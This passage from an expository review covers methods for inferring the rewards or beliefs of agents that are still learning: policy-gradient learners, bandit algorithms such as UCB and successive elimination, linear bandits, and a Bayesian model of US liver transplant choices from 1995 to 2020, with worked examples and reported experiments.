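0.1 × (θ₁ + 3θ₂) = −0.2

so θ = (1, −1). The driver values progress and dislikes leaving the track by the same amount per unit.

With noisy estimates and several updates, the equations won't all hold exactly. Ramponi and colleagues choose the θ that minimizes the total squared error:

θ̂ = ( Σ η_t² M_tᵀM_t )⁻¹ Σ η_t M_tᵀ(w_{t+1} − w_t)

The inverse exists unless some combination of features has an expected total whose gradient with respect to the policy parameters is zero at every observed step. A shaping bonus is one such combination, because its total from a fixed starting state is the same under every policy. If no combination of the features has zero gradient, a single update can determine θ, including its scale. An agent at its optimum is less informative because its parameters have stopped changing, which θ = 0 would also explain.

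An observer that has only trajectories estimates w_t by maximum likelihood and M_t with a standard policy-gradient estimator that doesn't require the transition probabilities. If the observer doesn't know the learning rates η_t either, it alternates between solving for them and solving for θ. In that case it can't determine the scale of θ, because doubling every η_t and halving θ leaves the equations unchanged.

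With n trajectories per policy, Ramponi and colleagues bound the error in θ̂ by a quantity that shrinks as 1/√n. Watching more updates reduces only part of this bound, because errors in M_t bias the least-squares estimate and this bias doesn't average out over updates.

They tested the method on a grid with five regions, with rewards of −3, −1, −5, 7 and 0. When the observer knew the policy parameters, it recovered the reward weights from one update if it had enough trajectories, and from several updates if it had only five short trajectories per update. The bias had no visible effect. When the observer had to estimate the policy parameters, it still recovered the weights from four kinds of learner, only one of which followed the gradient directly.

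Jacq and colleagues' method failed on that gradient learner, probably because the method assumes soft improvement, under which a policy that barely changes must be close to its final form. But a gradient learner with a small learning rate barely changes between updates even while it still acts almost at random. The soft-improvement formula then gives all actions nearly the same reward.

Ramponi and colleagues also succeeded with the hopping robot, where the earlier method had failed. But they gave the observer just two features, the distance the robot moved and the effort it used, and identifying the right features is much of the task of inferring a reward. With the robot arm, the recovered reward was usable but led to slower learning.

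### A few trajectories from each policy

A policy that changes after every episode produces only one trajectory, which is too little data to estimate it well. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues, 2024) deals with this by pooling neighbouring episodes. If the learning rate is small, 15 successive policies are nearly the same, so the observer fits a single policy to their bundled trajectories. The observer then trains a neural network, which needs no hand-picked features, to find rewards that explain the change in policy parameters from one bundle to the next. The observer has to know the learning rate and that the agent uses REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm.

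The size of the bundle involves a trade-off. Suppose that each bundle contains B trajectories of T steps, that the policy changes by at most ε between episodes, and that there are |Π| candidate policies. Sivakumar and colleagues bound the expected squared error in the first policy of a bundle by

4γ(B − 1)ε/(1 − γ) + 4 log(|Π|/δ)/(BT) + 2ε²(B − 1)²

A larger bundle reduces the middle term, which comes from having too little data, but increases the other two, which come from mixing different policies.

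However, the bound gives no useful guarantee for the paper's own experiment. With B = 15 and γ = 0.999, the first term is about 56,000ε. If an agent goes from choosing among three moves at random to always making the best one over 5,000 episodes, ε must be at least 0.00013. The first term is then above 7, while the error can never exceed 1.

In the experiment, the agent learned to cross a 7 × 7 grid to a goal worth 20, with penalties of 2 to 5 elsewhere. The observer had 333 bundles of 225 state-action pairs, and each bundle averaged fewer than five pairs per square. A policy trained on the recovered reward earned 57.8, compared with 57.5 for the agent. The observer could recover the rough shape of the reward from the first 750 episodes, well before the agent had finished training. Estimates varied most for squares that the agent rarely visited.

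Different weights in a neural network can also produce the same behaviour, so trajectories don't determine w. Sivakumar and colleagues reduce this problem by starting each fitted network from the previous one and using only its last layer. The result hardly changed when the observer's network had 8 or 24 hidden units instead of the agent's 16, but it fell to 46.9 with 32 units.

### Several learners, or a view of the parameters

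*Multi-Agent Learning from Learners* (Caliskan, Chini and Maghsudi, 2023) extends the soft-improvement approach to several agents that learn while interacting. Unlike most earlier work on such games, it doesn't assume that the agents have reached an equilibrium. In the paper's tests, the recovered rewards correlated strongly with the true ones.

Another line of work assumes that the observer can see the learner's parameters directly. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025), agents start one after another from random points and follow noisy gradients. The observer divides each change in the parameters by a step size to get the gradient. It then takes its own random walk through the parameter space, moving along the gradients it recovered near its current position and adding noise.

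*Langevin Dynamics for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms* (2020) shows that the walk visits each point w with a frequency proportional to exp(βR(w)), where β is a constant and R is the agents' objective. The log of the visit frequencies therefore gives R up to a scale and an additive constant, without any features. But R(w) is the payoff from a full set of parameters, so it doesn't show which states or actions the agents like.

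*Finite-Sample Bounds for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Passive Langevin Dynamics* (2023) adds error bounds for limited data. The learner in *Malliavin Calculus for Counterfactual Gradient Estimation in Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restarts at random and adds noise to its steps so that its gradients cover the whole space. This helps an observer, but few people or animals learn this way.

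### Without the update rule

All these methods require the observer to know how the learner updates its policy from experience. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask what the observer can learn without that knowledge. If the observer knows only that the learner has low regret, it may be able to find the best action but not the values of the others, because the learner might pick the best action from the start and never try anything else.

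For an MDP, they propose that the observer copy the learner's latest action in each state. They state that this loses at most the learner's regret plus one unit per state. The bound can fail if mistakes are irreversible, because a wrong guess in a state where the observer hasn't yet seen the learner act could trap the observer and reduce its reward at every later step.

The observer can recover more if the learner makes softmax choices with a known λ and its estimates of the actions' values converge to the true values. The observer can then ignore the order of the choices, count how often the learner took each action in each state, and convert the frequencies into values as if the learner's policy had been fixed. This works because early mistakes make up a shrinking share of the counts. The guarantee that the inferred values approach the true ones assumes that the values in each state add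 up to a known total, because softmax choices reveal only the differences between them. The guarantee becomes weak when the learner takes some actions very rarely.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* suggests another way to do without the learner's update rule. An observer could treat successive stages of one learner as separate imperfect agents, if the observer knew an upper bound on how much reward the learner was losing at each stage.

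Methods that use the update rule need enough data from each policy to estimate that policy. Jacq and colleagues chose PPO partly because it keeps its policy fixed while it collects a batch of experience, and they note that the problem is harder when a learner updates after every action. Bandit learners usually update after every action, so a bandit log often contains only one choice per policy, which is too little to estimate the policy's action probabilities. Pooling neighbouring rounds works only if the policy changes slowly, and a UCB learner can switch machines after a single pull.

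## A bandit learner whose algorithm is known

Some bandit learners choose arms deterministically, so the observer has no action probabilities to estimate. These learners compare the arms' average payouts so far, using margins that depend only on how often they have pulled each arm. An observer who knows the algorithm can calculate these margins by counting pulls. If the learner switches from one arm to another between consecutive pulls, the difference between the two arms' average payouts must be very close to the margin.

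Guo and colleagues used this idea to estimate payouts from a single run. Their learner plays for T rounds and has K arms with payouts between 0 and 1, where one arm has a higher average payout than all the others. The observer sees only the order in which the learner pulls the arms. Ranking the arms is easy, because a good learner pulls better arms more often, but measuring the gaps between their average payouts is harder.

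The observer also has to know exactly which algorithm the learner uses. Guo and colleagues think this is reasonable for designed experiments, where researchers often use a standard algorithm such as UCB, but it is much less reasonable when the learner is a person in a casino.

### When a learner gives up on an arm

The simplest case is successive elimination. The learner pulls every arm once, then every arm again, and so on, dropping arms that look bad enough. After n pulls of each arm, it computes a confidence width:

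C(n) = √(2 log T / n)

C(n) is the same as the bonus in the UCB rule. An arm's average after n pulls is very unlikely to be further than C(n) from its true mean. The learner drops an arm when its average is at least 2C(n) below the highest average, because the arm is no better even if both averages are off by C(n). Once only one arm is left, the learner pulls it for the rest of the run.

Suppose that the learner pulls an arm n times and never again. The observer can reason as follows.

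1. After n − 1 pulls the learner kept the arm, so its average was less than 2C(n − 1) below the highest.
2. After n pulls the learner dropped it, so its average was at least 2C(n) below the highest.
3. One more pull hardly changes the widths or the averages, so the difference between the averages was almost exactly 2C(n).

The difference between the averages is in turn an estimate of the difference between the true means, so the observer's estimate of the gap is

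Δ̂ = 2C(n) = 2√(2 log T / n)

With T = 10,000, 2 log T is 18.4. If the learner drops an arm after 300 pulls, C(n) is 0.248 and the estimated gap is about 0.50. If it drops the arm after 1,200 pulls, four times as many, the estimated gap halves to about 0.25.

The approximation in the third step introduces very little error. At 300 pulls, one more pull reduces 2C(n) by less than 0.001 and moves each average by at most 0.0033. Random variation in the payouts matters more. The average of 300 payouts between 0 and 1 can have a standard deviation of up to 0.029, so the difference between two such averages can easily be off by 0.04. At 1,200 pulls, it can easily be off by 0.02. In each case, the error is about 8 per cent of the estimated gap.

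An observer who knows the best arm's mean reward can subtract the gap to get the other arm's mean reward. If the best arm's mean reward is 0.9, the mean reward of the arm that lasted 300 pulls is about 0.4.

### A learner that keeps coming back

A UCB learner never permanently stops pulling any arm. As it pulls the best arm, that arm's bonus shrinks, and eventually a worse arm has the higher score again. The observer therefore looks for a point where the learner pulls the worse arm and then returns to the best one.

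The UCB player in the opening section had pulled machine A 100 times and went back to it once machine B had had 43 pulls. The observer can compute the bonuses around that moment:

| Pulls of B so far | Bonus of B | Bonus of A | Next pull | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 0.574 | 0.372 | B | A's average is at most 0.202 higher |
| 43 | 0.567 | 0.372 | A | A's average is at least 0.195 higher |

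The true difference between the averages is 0.2. A single pull of B gave only an upper limit, but the return to A gives a lower limit just below it.

For a whole run, the observer takes the arm with the most pulls to be the best. For each of the others, it finds the last pull that the learner followed, sooner or later, with a pull of the best arm. If the arm had n pulls at that point and the best arm had n*, the estimate is

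Δ̂ = C(n) − C(n*)

The last such pull is the most useful because the averages then rest on the most data.

The two formulas can give very different estimates from the same counts. Suppose again that T = 10,000 and that an arm has had 300 pulls. Its estimated gap is 0.50 under successive elimination. Under UCB, if the best arm has had the other 9,700 pulls, the estimated gap is 0.248 − 0.044, or about 0.20.

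### How accurate the estimates can be

Guo and colleagues prove a limit that holds for any algorithm and any way of estimating. Let n now stand for the expected number of times that the learner pulls a given arm. For any set of payouts in the middle of the range (between 0.25 and 0.75), there is a second set, differing only in what that arm pays, such that under at least one of the two the observer's average error is no smaller than

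1/(16√n)

The proof starts from a small change in the arm's mean payout. This change can affect the learner's behaviour only through the roughly n payouts it gets from that arm. Nobody can reliably distinguish two coins from n tosses if their chances of heads differ by much less than 1/√n. If the learner can't detect the difference in payouts, its choices won't reveal it. The limit would be the same if the observer could also see the rewards.

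For both successive elimination and UCB, the estimators above come close to this limit. Their average error is at most a constant times

√( log(n√K) / n )

An observer who saw every reward and averaged them would have an error on the order of 1/√n. Not seeing the rewards therefore increases the error by at most a constant and a logarithmic factor, and the number of arms has little effect. This result is surprisingly strong, given that an observer watching a player who has already settled on one of the same arms learns only which arm is best.

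The result was also difficult to prove because a learner is most likely to drop an arm just after a run of bad luck, so the arm's average at that moment tends to be too low. For UCB, Guo and colleagues also had to show that the learner has pulled both arms often enough by the moment the observer uses for its estimate.

The guarantee needs a run long enough for the best arm to stand out. The condition for the standard widths is

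T ≥ 64 log T × Σ 1/Δ², with the sum running over the worse arms

With 10,000 rounds and a single worse arm, the theorem requires a gap of at least 0.243, so an arm with a gap of 0.25 only just qualifies. The theorem doesn't cover smaller gaps, though the method may well work for them.

### Better learners are harder to learn from

A standard learner pulls a worse arm on the order of log T/Δ² times. By the error bound, the error as a share of the gap therefore shrinks very slowly, roughly as 1/√(log T). In the example it was about 8 per cent for T = 10,000, and halving it would require quadrupling log T, which means 10¹⁶ rounds. Petriconi and colleagues, who estimate the learner's beliefs rather than the true payouts, likewise note of the lower bound that errors shrink as a power of T only if the learner explores more than it needs to.

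Guo and colleagues include such learners by adding a parameter α, between 0 and 1, and replacing log T in the confidence width with (T^α − 1)/α, which approaches log T as α approaches 0. With T = 10,000 and α = 0.25, the new term is 36 instead of 9.2, so the learner pulls each worse arm about four times as often. This reduces the observer's error by about half but makes the learner's regret about four times as high.

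With two arms, regret is simply the gap times the number of pulls of the worse arm. The limit on the observer's error therefore becomes, apart from a constant,

√( Δ / regret )

The estimators achieve this up to a logarithmic factor. If the learner has four times the regret, the observer can achieve half the error, but the observer could learn nothing about the size of the gap from a learner that made no mistakes. The observer usually can't control how much the learner explores. But someone who designs an experiment and expects others to study the log could choose a larger α so that the learner explores more.

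### Exploration that doesn't depend on rewards

High regret alone is not enough. An explore-then-commit learner pulls arms at random for about T^(2/3) rounds (464 when T = 10,000), then commits to the arm with the highest average reward. Its regret also grows as T^(2/3), more slowly than T, so it counts as a low-regret learner, and it explores far more than UCB does.

Yet the observer learns nothing about rewards from the learner's exploration. Suppose one arm yields 0.6 and the other yields either 0.5 or 0.1. In both cases the learner pulls the two arms at random 464 times and then, most likely, settles on the first. The observer can tell which arm did better but cannot estimate the gap, even though the learner can estimate it from the several hundred rewards it has seen.

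Therefore, no method can work for every low-regret learner. For a method to work, the learner has to treat a nearly good arm differently from a terrible one while it is still exploring. An observer who only wants to act well can ignore exploration, as Kong and colleagues do by discarding the early rounds.

One might hope to do without the details of the algorithm as long as the learner's exploration does respond to rewards. Good learners pull a worse arm on the order of log T/Δ² times, which suggests estimating every gap by

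Δ̂ = C₀ √(log T / n)

for some fixed constant C₀. Guo and colleagues show that this doesn't work. The theory gives only a range for the number of pulls. If all the observer knows is that n lies between 2 and 8 times log T/Δ², then the same count fits gaps that differ by a factor of two. Watching for longer doesn't narrow the range, so the error never shrinks to zero.

The difficulty comes from the unknown constant, since the counts themselves can be very informative. The estimator for successive elimination has exactly this form, with C₀ = 2√2. For UCB, *Inference with the Upper Confidence Bound Algorithm* (2024) proves that each arm's count gets ever closer, in relative terms, to a fixed number that depends on the payouts. Statisticians call such an algorithm stable. *On Instability of Minimax Optimal Optimism-Based Bandit Algorithms* (2025) studies some UCB-style algorithms that are not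 stable.

Stability may also help with learners that explore at random, a case that Guo and colleagues left open. Han (2026), in *Thompson sampling*, shows that this algorithm's counts also become predictable in long runs, unless several arms tie for best. An observer who knew how the predicted count depends on the gap could in principle infer the gap from the count. Han's aim, however, is to help analysts who do see the rewards compute valid confidence intervals.

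### If the observer doesn't know the width

Suppose the observer knows that the learner uses successive elimination but doesn't know the constant that multiplies its confidence widths. The estimated gaps are then all wrong by the same factor, so their ratios are unaffected, and the arm that lasted 300 pulls still has twice the gap of the one that lasted 1,200. Guo and colleagues point out that such relative comparisons are often enough in practice.

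The observer can't tell large payouts from narrow confidence intervals, because both make the learner drop bad arms sooner. The same ambiguity of scale arises with a softmax agent whose λ is unknown.

### Simulated learners and battery charging

Guo and colleagues tested the estimators on simulated learners. In one test, two arms gave average rewards of 1 and 0.5, with a standard deviation of 1, and the learner played 500 to 5,000 rounds. They tried α = 0.15 and α = 0.25. With the larger α, the errors were smaller and fell faster as the number of rounds increased. When they plotted the mean squared error against regret, the results for both values of α fell on a single line, and the squared error halved when the regret doubled, as the theory predicts.

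In another test, four arms had rewards of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The observer's estimates were worst for the arm with reward 0, because the learner stopped choosing it soonest.

Guo and colleagues also applied the method to battery charging. Engineers want to know which sequence of charging currents makes a battery last longest. Because each test takes a long time, they use bandit algorithms to decide what to test next. Each charging protocol is an arm, and its payout is the number of cycles the battery survives. Guo and colleagues took 20 protocols from a real set of 224, used measurements and physical simulations to fit a bell curve to the battery lifetimes under each one, and ran a UCB learner on these 20 arms. The observer then estimated the battery lifetime under each protocol from the order in which the learner tested them.

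The estimates for the tracked protocols improved as the run grew longer. In a further test, with α = 0.001, which makes the algorithm almost the standard UCB rule, the errors shrank across a large set of protocols as the number of rounds rose from 25,000 to 70,000.

The data covered a low and a high temperature range. All the protocols gave similar lifetimes at low temperatures, between 901 and 962 cycles, but at high temperatures the lifetimes ranged from 573 to 1,208 cycles. One protocol gave about 940 cycles in the low range and 970 in the high range. The observer estimated its lifetime more accurately in the low range, because there it was nearly as good as the best protocol and the learner kept testing it.

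A third set of tests used data on how strongly fruit-fly genes affect the replication of the influenza virus. The observer's error for one gene was almost the same whether the learner chose among 100, 200 or 400 genes, which agrees with the error bound's weak dependence on K.

All these learners were programs that followed the assumed algorithm exactly. The tests are good evidence that the estimators work for such programs, but they don't show that the method would work on a human experimenter's log. Guo and colleagues note that people are known to randomize when they explore, which neither formula allows for.

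### Arms that share a reward parameter

So far each arm has had its own reward, which the learner could learn about only by pulling that arm. *One Shot Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Linear Bandits* (Guha, James and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to the linear reward model, in which an arm with features x gives a reward of ⟨θ, x⟩ plus noise. The arms are the same in every round, but there may be thousands of them. The observer wants to estimate the d numbers in θ.

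Counting pulls is no longer much use, because every payout changes the learner's estimate of θ and hence its estimate of every arm. A learner can reject an arm it has barely tried because the payouts of other arms show that it must be bad.

The learner in this case uses phased elimination, a relative of successive elimination. Its tolerance ε is 1/2 in phase 1 and halves with each new phase. Each phase has three steps.

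1. The learner chooses a mix of the surviving arms whose payouts will let it estimate all the survivors accurately, and pulls each arm in the mix a planned number of times. It may leave many arms out.
2. It estimates θ by least squares from this phase's payouts alone.
3. It drops every arm whose estimated payout is more than 2ε below the highest.

Halving the tolerance takes about four times as many pulls, so the last phase makes up most of the run.

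An arm that the learner drops in one phase survived the phase before, when the tolerance was twice as large. Apart from errors in the learner's estimates, its gap is therefore between 2ε and 4ε. This range becomes narrower with each phase, so the observer learns most about the arms that last longest. The gap is between 0.5 and 1 for an arm dropped in phase 2, and between about 0.03 and 0.06 for an arm dropped in phase 6, where ε is 1/64.

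### From d arms to θ

Guha and colleagues assign the same gap to every arm dropped in the last phase. It is a figure between 2ε and 4ε that depends on how precisely the learner estimates payouts. If the observer knows what the best arm pays, each dropped arm then gives one linear equation:

⟨θ, x⟩ = best payout − assigned gap

With d unknowns, the observer needs d such equations. The observer looks for arms spread evenly around the best one, because two arms with nearly the same features give nearly the same equation, and small errors in the rewards then cause large errors in θ. With two features, this means one arm on each side of the best arm, and with three features, three arms in a triangle around it. Each must have been dropped in the last phase and be far enough from the best arm. The observer then estimates θ by least squares.

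Take a case with two features in which the arms are the points of a circle of radius 1. The true parameter is θ = (1, 0), so the best arm is (1, 0), which pays 1. An arm at an angle of 15 degrees pays cos 15° = 0.966, and one at −20 degrees pays 0.940. Their gaps are 0.034 and 0.060, so suppose the learner dropped both in phase 6. The observer assigns each a gap of 3ε = 0.047 and solves

0.966θ₁ + 0.259θ₂ = 0.953

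0.940θ₁ − 0.342θ₂ = 0.953

The solution is θ = (0.998, −0.044). The length is almost exactly right, and the direction is wrong by 2.5 degrees.

The observer needs outside information for this, namely the best arm, the best payout and the set of surviving arms in every phase. Guha and colleagues say that the observer could use the most frequently pulled arm in place of the best one, and that without the best payout it could still estimate payouts up to a constant. Knowing the surviving sets is a stronger assumption, because a log of choices doesn't show when the learner drops an arm that it wasn't pulling anyway. Their estimator uses only the surviving sets and the facts about the best arm, not the individual choices. It would be better suited to an observer who can see a company's shortlist of products shrink than to one who sees only which product the company tries each day.

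### The rate depends on the shape of the set of arms

The assigned payouts are wrong by an amount on the order of ε. Solving the equations divides that error by the angle between the chosen arms and the best one, so the estimate is better if arms with small gaps lie far from the best arm. Guha and colleagues describe this with a number ω. The observer must be able to find suitable arms with a gap on the order of ε at an angle on the order of ε^(1/ω) or more. The error in θ is then on the order of

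ε / ε^(1/ω) = ε^(1 − 1/ω)

The run contains on the order of 1/ε² pulls, so ε is on the order of 1/√T, and the error becomes

T^( −(ω − 1)/(2ω) )

On a circle, an arm at a small angle has a gap of about half the angle squared, so ω = 2. Other shapes give other rates:

| Shape near the best arm | ω | Error in θ |
|---|---|---|
| A sharp corner | 1 | no guarantee |
| Round | 2 | T^(−1/4) |
| Flatter than a circle | 4 | T^(−3/8) |
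| Almost flat | very large | close to T^(−1/2) |

The error also grows with the number of features, d, at most linearly. The method fails if there are too few arms for the observer to find one in each of the d directions.

Guha and colleagues prove a lower bound of order √(d/T) on the estimation error, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a given θ, no observer can reliably distinguish it from some other parameter about that far away, even with access to the rewards. The method comes close to this dependence on T only when ω is very large.

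### Why sharing θ helps

With separate arms, the observer's error shrank roughly as 1/√(log T), where T is the number of rounds. Increasing T from 10,000 to 100 million reduces 1/√(log T) by 29 per cent and T^(−1/4) by 90 per cent.

Part of the reason is that when arms share θ, every payout is evidence about θ, so the learner can find out what a bad arm pays by pulling good ones. If the arms were separate, it could learn about a bad arm only by pulling it, which a good learner soon stops doing.

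But sharing θ isn't enough by itself. Banerjee, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Exploration in Linear Bandits with Rich Action Sets*, measure how much a learner learns about θ in the direction it explores least. They cite an earlier result that when the second-best arm is worse than the best by a fixed amount, a good learner is guaranteed only on the order of log T information in that direction, which is no better than with separate arms. They then prove that if the arms form a smooth curved surface, such as a sphere, any learner whose regret is on the order of √T gathers information at least on the order of √T in every direction. The error in θ then falls as T^(−1/4), the same rate as in the table for a round set.

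A curved set always contains arms that are only slightly worse than the best, so the learner can never finish ruling out the alternatives. If θ has length 1, an arm on a sphere at a small angle from the best arm earns less reward by about half the angle squared, and it provides information about the component of θ perpendicular to the best arm in proportion to the angle squared. Information is therefore proportional to regret, and the error is on the order of 1/√regret, as with two separate arms and a fixed gap. But regret here is on the order of √T, while a standard learner with separate arms has regret on the order of log T. By this reasoning, an observer of such a learner on a sphere cannot expect an error below the order of T^(−1/4).

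### Tests on geometric shapes and film ratings

Guha and colleagues ran phased elimination on 4,000 arms with three to eight features, drawn from the surface of a diamond shape, a sphere or a rounded cube. Each run lasted three to six phases. With six to eight features, the observer's error fell roughly as T^(−0.41) to T^(−0.49).

That is faster than the theory predicts for the sphere. The theorem gives no guarantee for the diamond, because the best point of a diamond is normally at a corner. These runs were probably too short to show the long-run rate, since each fitted line uses at most four run lengths, but they do show that the error falls as runs get longer.

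The error also rose with the number of features. On the sphere it was 1 per cent of the length of θ with three features and 28 per cent with eight. With eight features, the learner's own final estimate of θ had an error of 114 per cent. The learner doesn't need an accurate θ to recognize a good arm, and it estimates θ only from the last phase, when the surviving arms are all close together, whereas the observer is given the exact reward of the best arm.

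In a more realistic test, the learner was a film recommendation system and θ was a user's taste. Guha and colleagues took the ratings of 4,000 films by 6,000 users from MovieLens, a public collection of 25 million ratings, and used them to compute a list of d numbers for each film and each user. They then picked a user, let the system recommend films for six phases, and had the observer estimate the user's numbers. They repeated the test for ten users, and did the same with Amazon reviews of digital music. The average errors, as a share of the length of θ, were:

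| Features | Films: observer | Films: learner | Music: observer | Music: learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.004 | 0.13 | 0.002 |
| 4 | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.59 |

Always guessing θ = 0 would score 1, so these estimates contain information about a user's taste, but they are rough. With two features, the learner, which sees the ratings, does about 70 times better than the observer. Real films also don't form the smooth, dense surface around a user's favourite that the theorem requires.

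## Liver transplant decisions: a contextual learner whose whole history is modelled

When a donor liver becomes available, transplant clinicians choose one patient from a waiting list. Nobody can write down the algorithm they follow. The organ and the patients differ every time, and medical understanding of transplantation has changed repeatedly over the past few decades. Hüyük and colleagues, who named the inverse contextual bandit problem, model the whole history of such choices, including the early ones that Kong and colleagues discard.

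The goal is to recover both θ and how the clinicians' beliefs about it changed over time. A health authority could turn an estimate of θ into a new guideline, and clinicians who followed it could do better than those in the data, who were still learning θ. The changes in belief show whether an existing guideline worked. Suppose a guideline tells clinicians to rely on features A and B instead of C. If the inferred weight on A then rises while the weight on B stays flat, the authority knows to revise the part about B. The methods of Jacq et al. and Ramponi et al. estimate only the reward, so they can't show this.

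### A clinician who learns from each transplant

The model treats all the clinicians as one learner. Its belief about θ in round t is a bell curve in several dimensions, with mean μ_t and covariance matrix Σ_t. The matrix records how unsure the learner is about each weight in θ and how those uncertainties are related. Each round has four steps.

1. The learner draws a parameter θ_t from its belief.
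2. It picks a patient by softmax choice, with probability proportional to exp(⟨θ_t, x⟩/λ), where x describes the match between the patient and the liver.
3. It receives the reward r_t = ⟨θ, x⟩ plus noise with variance σ². The observer doesn't see this reward.
4. It updates its belief by Bayes' rule, using the features x of the patient it picked:

Σ_{t+1} = ( Σ_t⁻¹ + xxᵀ/σ² )⁻¹

μ_{t+1} = Σ_{t+1} ( Σ_t⁻¹μ_t + r_t x/σ² )

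This is Thompson sampling with added softmax noise. As before, an observer who knows the starting belief and σ can track the learner's uncertainty without seeing rewards. To find the means of the learner's beliefs, the observer has to infer the rewards, using evidence from later choices.

Suppose patients differ only in a severity score, the learner's first belief about the score's weight has mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise variance is also 1. The learner gives the first liver to a patient with a score of 1. By the formulas, the variance of its belief falls to 1/2 and the mean becomes half the reward. If the observer's current guess at θ is 0.6, its best guess at this reward is also 0.6.

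In the next round, the learner chooses between a patient with a score of 1 and one with a score of 0. If it picks the sicker patient, the first reward was probably higher than the observer thought, and the observer's estimate of it rises to 0.94 (ignoring softmax noise). If it picks the other patient, the estimate falls to about 0.

### Filling in the missing rewards

Over a long history, each choice is evidence about all the rewards that came before it. The observer also doesn't know θ or the starting belief. Hüyük and colleagues handle this with a version of expectation–maximization, a standard method that alternates between filling in hidden quantities and improving the estimates that depend on them.

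1. Guess θ and the starting belief.
2. Draw a complete list of rewards. If the observer holds the parameters θ₁, θ₂, … fixed for the moment, the rewards follow a joint bell curve with a known formula. A reward is plausible if it is close to ⟨θ, x⟩ under the current guess at θ and if it leads to beliefs that fit the later θ_t.
3. Calculate the learner's beliefs from those rewards, and draw a new θ_t for each round. To do this, take two candidates from that round's belief and compare how probable each makes the learner's actual choice. If the first makes it at least as probable as the second, keep the first. If it makes it only 30 per cent as probable, keep the first with probability 0.3 and otherwise keep the second.
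4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times to get a large sample of possible histories.
5. Adjust θ and the starting belief slightly, in the direction that makes the sampled histories more probable, and go back to step 2.

The tests used 100 passes, each with 1,000 sampled histories after a warm-up of another 1,000. The method outputs one estimate of θ and a collection of possible belief paths, whose spread shows how uncertain the observer should be. For some learners, a formula can replace the sampling.

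Hüyük and colleagues prove that their formula for the rewards is correct, but they don't guarantee that the estimate approaches the true θ as the history gets longer. It can't do so quickly if the learner starts out confident, because θ influences the choices only through the learner's beliefs, and a confident learner's beliefs change little. If the variance of the first belief in the example were 0.01 instead of 1, a reward of 2 would move the mean by only 0.02. The observer's estimate of θ would then depend mostly on the observer's initial assumptions.

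### Beliefs that change smoothly

Clinicians also change their minds for reasons other than their own patients' outcomes, such as a new study or a new rule. The second algorithm therefore leaves the learner's update rule unspecified. It assumes only that each mean belief μ_t equals the previous one plus a small random step, and that θ_t varies around μ_t with a fixed spread.

The observer again alternates between two kinds of draw. Given the parameters θ_t, it draws the whole path of means from a normal distribution with a known formula, which in effect smooths the θ_t over time. Given the path, it redraws each θ_t as in step 3 above. With the settings Hüyük and colleagues used, a typical step changes each weight by 0.007, which gives a typical net change of about 0.35 over 2,500 choices.

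This model doesn't include any rewards. It can describe how the learner's priorities changed, but it can't estimate the true θ.

### Liver allocation from 1995 to 2020

Hüyük and colleagues applied the second algorithm to records from the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which runs the US organ allocation system. The records covered 308,912 patients who waited for or received a liver. Excluding children, patients who never had a transplant and records with missing values left 31,059 patients, each with a different donor. Hüyük and colleagues sampled 2,500 of these transplants. For each one, the options were the patient who received the liver and two others picked at random from the waiting list at the time.

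Each option had eight features: age, weight difference, blood-group mismatch, dialysis, life support and three blood test results. The tests measure creatinine (a sign of kidney function), bilirubin (a pigment that a healthy liver clears) and INR (how slowly the blood clots). A feature's importance was the absolute value of its weight divided by the sum of the absolute values for all eight.

The three blood tests make up the MELD score, which measures how severe a patient's liver disease is:

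9.57 log(creatinine) + 11.2 log(INR) + 3.78 log(bilirubin)

The changes that the algorithm found match several changes in allocation policy, although it had no information about policy:

| Inferred change | Policy at the time |
|---|---|
| INR and creatinine, the least important features in 2000, gain importance | MELD score introduced in 2002 |
| INR and creatinine lose importance towards the end of the decade | Growing use of "exception points", which give priority to patients with conditions such as liver cancer |
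| INR and creatinine gain importance again from 2015 | Cap on exception points introduced in 2015 |
| Bilirubin gains importance only from 2008 | No obvious match |

This is decent evidence that the method can detect a change in practice. The bilirubin result is harder to interpret. Hüyük and colleagues suggest that bilirubin's small weight in the MELD score hid its importance until patients became sicker overall. That may be right, but they thought of it after seeing the result. They themselves warn that an observer should decide which changes to look for before running the method, and that explaining whatever trends turn up isn't a valid use of it.

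It is also doubtful that the study measured beliefs. The rules changed in 2002, and clinicians who followed the new score would have produced the same rise in the importance of INR and creatinine whatever they thought of the score. Hüyük and colleagues accept this limit, saying that the method describes how an agent is effectively behaving and doesn't identify its real intentions.

The inferred weights also depend on which patients are included as options. A patient picked at random from the waiting list may never have been a serious candidate for that liver, perhaps because they lived too far away. The weights therefore show how recipients differed from other patients on the list, which may not be how clinicians chose between the serious candidates.

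The records contain no reward to compare with the estimates. They show who survived, but Hüyük and colleagues preferred to leave outcomes out, because using survival as the reward would have meant assuming how much clinicians valued it and how each outcome changed their beliefs.

They also didn't test whether the method could predict choices it hadn't seen because, they say, withholding choices would distort the inferred path of beliefs. This is a good reason for the first algorithm, in which each belief depends on every earlier choice, but a less convincing one for the second, in which beliefs drift independently of the choices. For the second, they could have hidden every tenth transplant and predicted it from the ones before and after.

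### Seven simulated clinicians

To measure accuracy, Hüyük and colleagues simulated agents whose beliefs they knew. They kept the real features of 500 livers and of two patients for each liver, and calculated a "true" θ by regressing the survival times of real recipients on the eight features. Seven kinds of agent then allocated the livers.

The table gives the error in the estimated beliefs, which is the sum of the absolute errors in the eight weights, averaged over all rounds and five runs. The first column of figures is for an observer who ignores the choices and guesses that all the weights are equal. The second is for Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which fits one fixed reward to the whole history.

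| Agent | Equal weights | One fixed reward | Bayesian beliefs | Smooth beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows θ from the start | 0.477 | 0.252 | 0.120 | 0.201 |
| Learns as the Bayesian model assumes | 0.395 | 0.206 | 0.140 | 0.178 |
| Same, but favours uncertain options, like a UCB learner | 0.391 | 0.241 | 0.121 | 0.152 |
| Same, but never explores on purpose | 0.385 | 0.248 | 0.120 | 0.149 |
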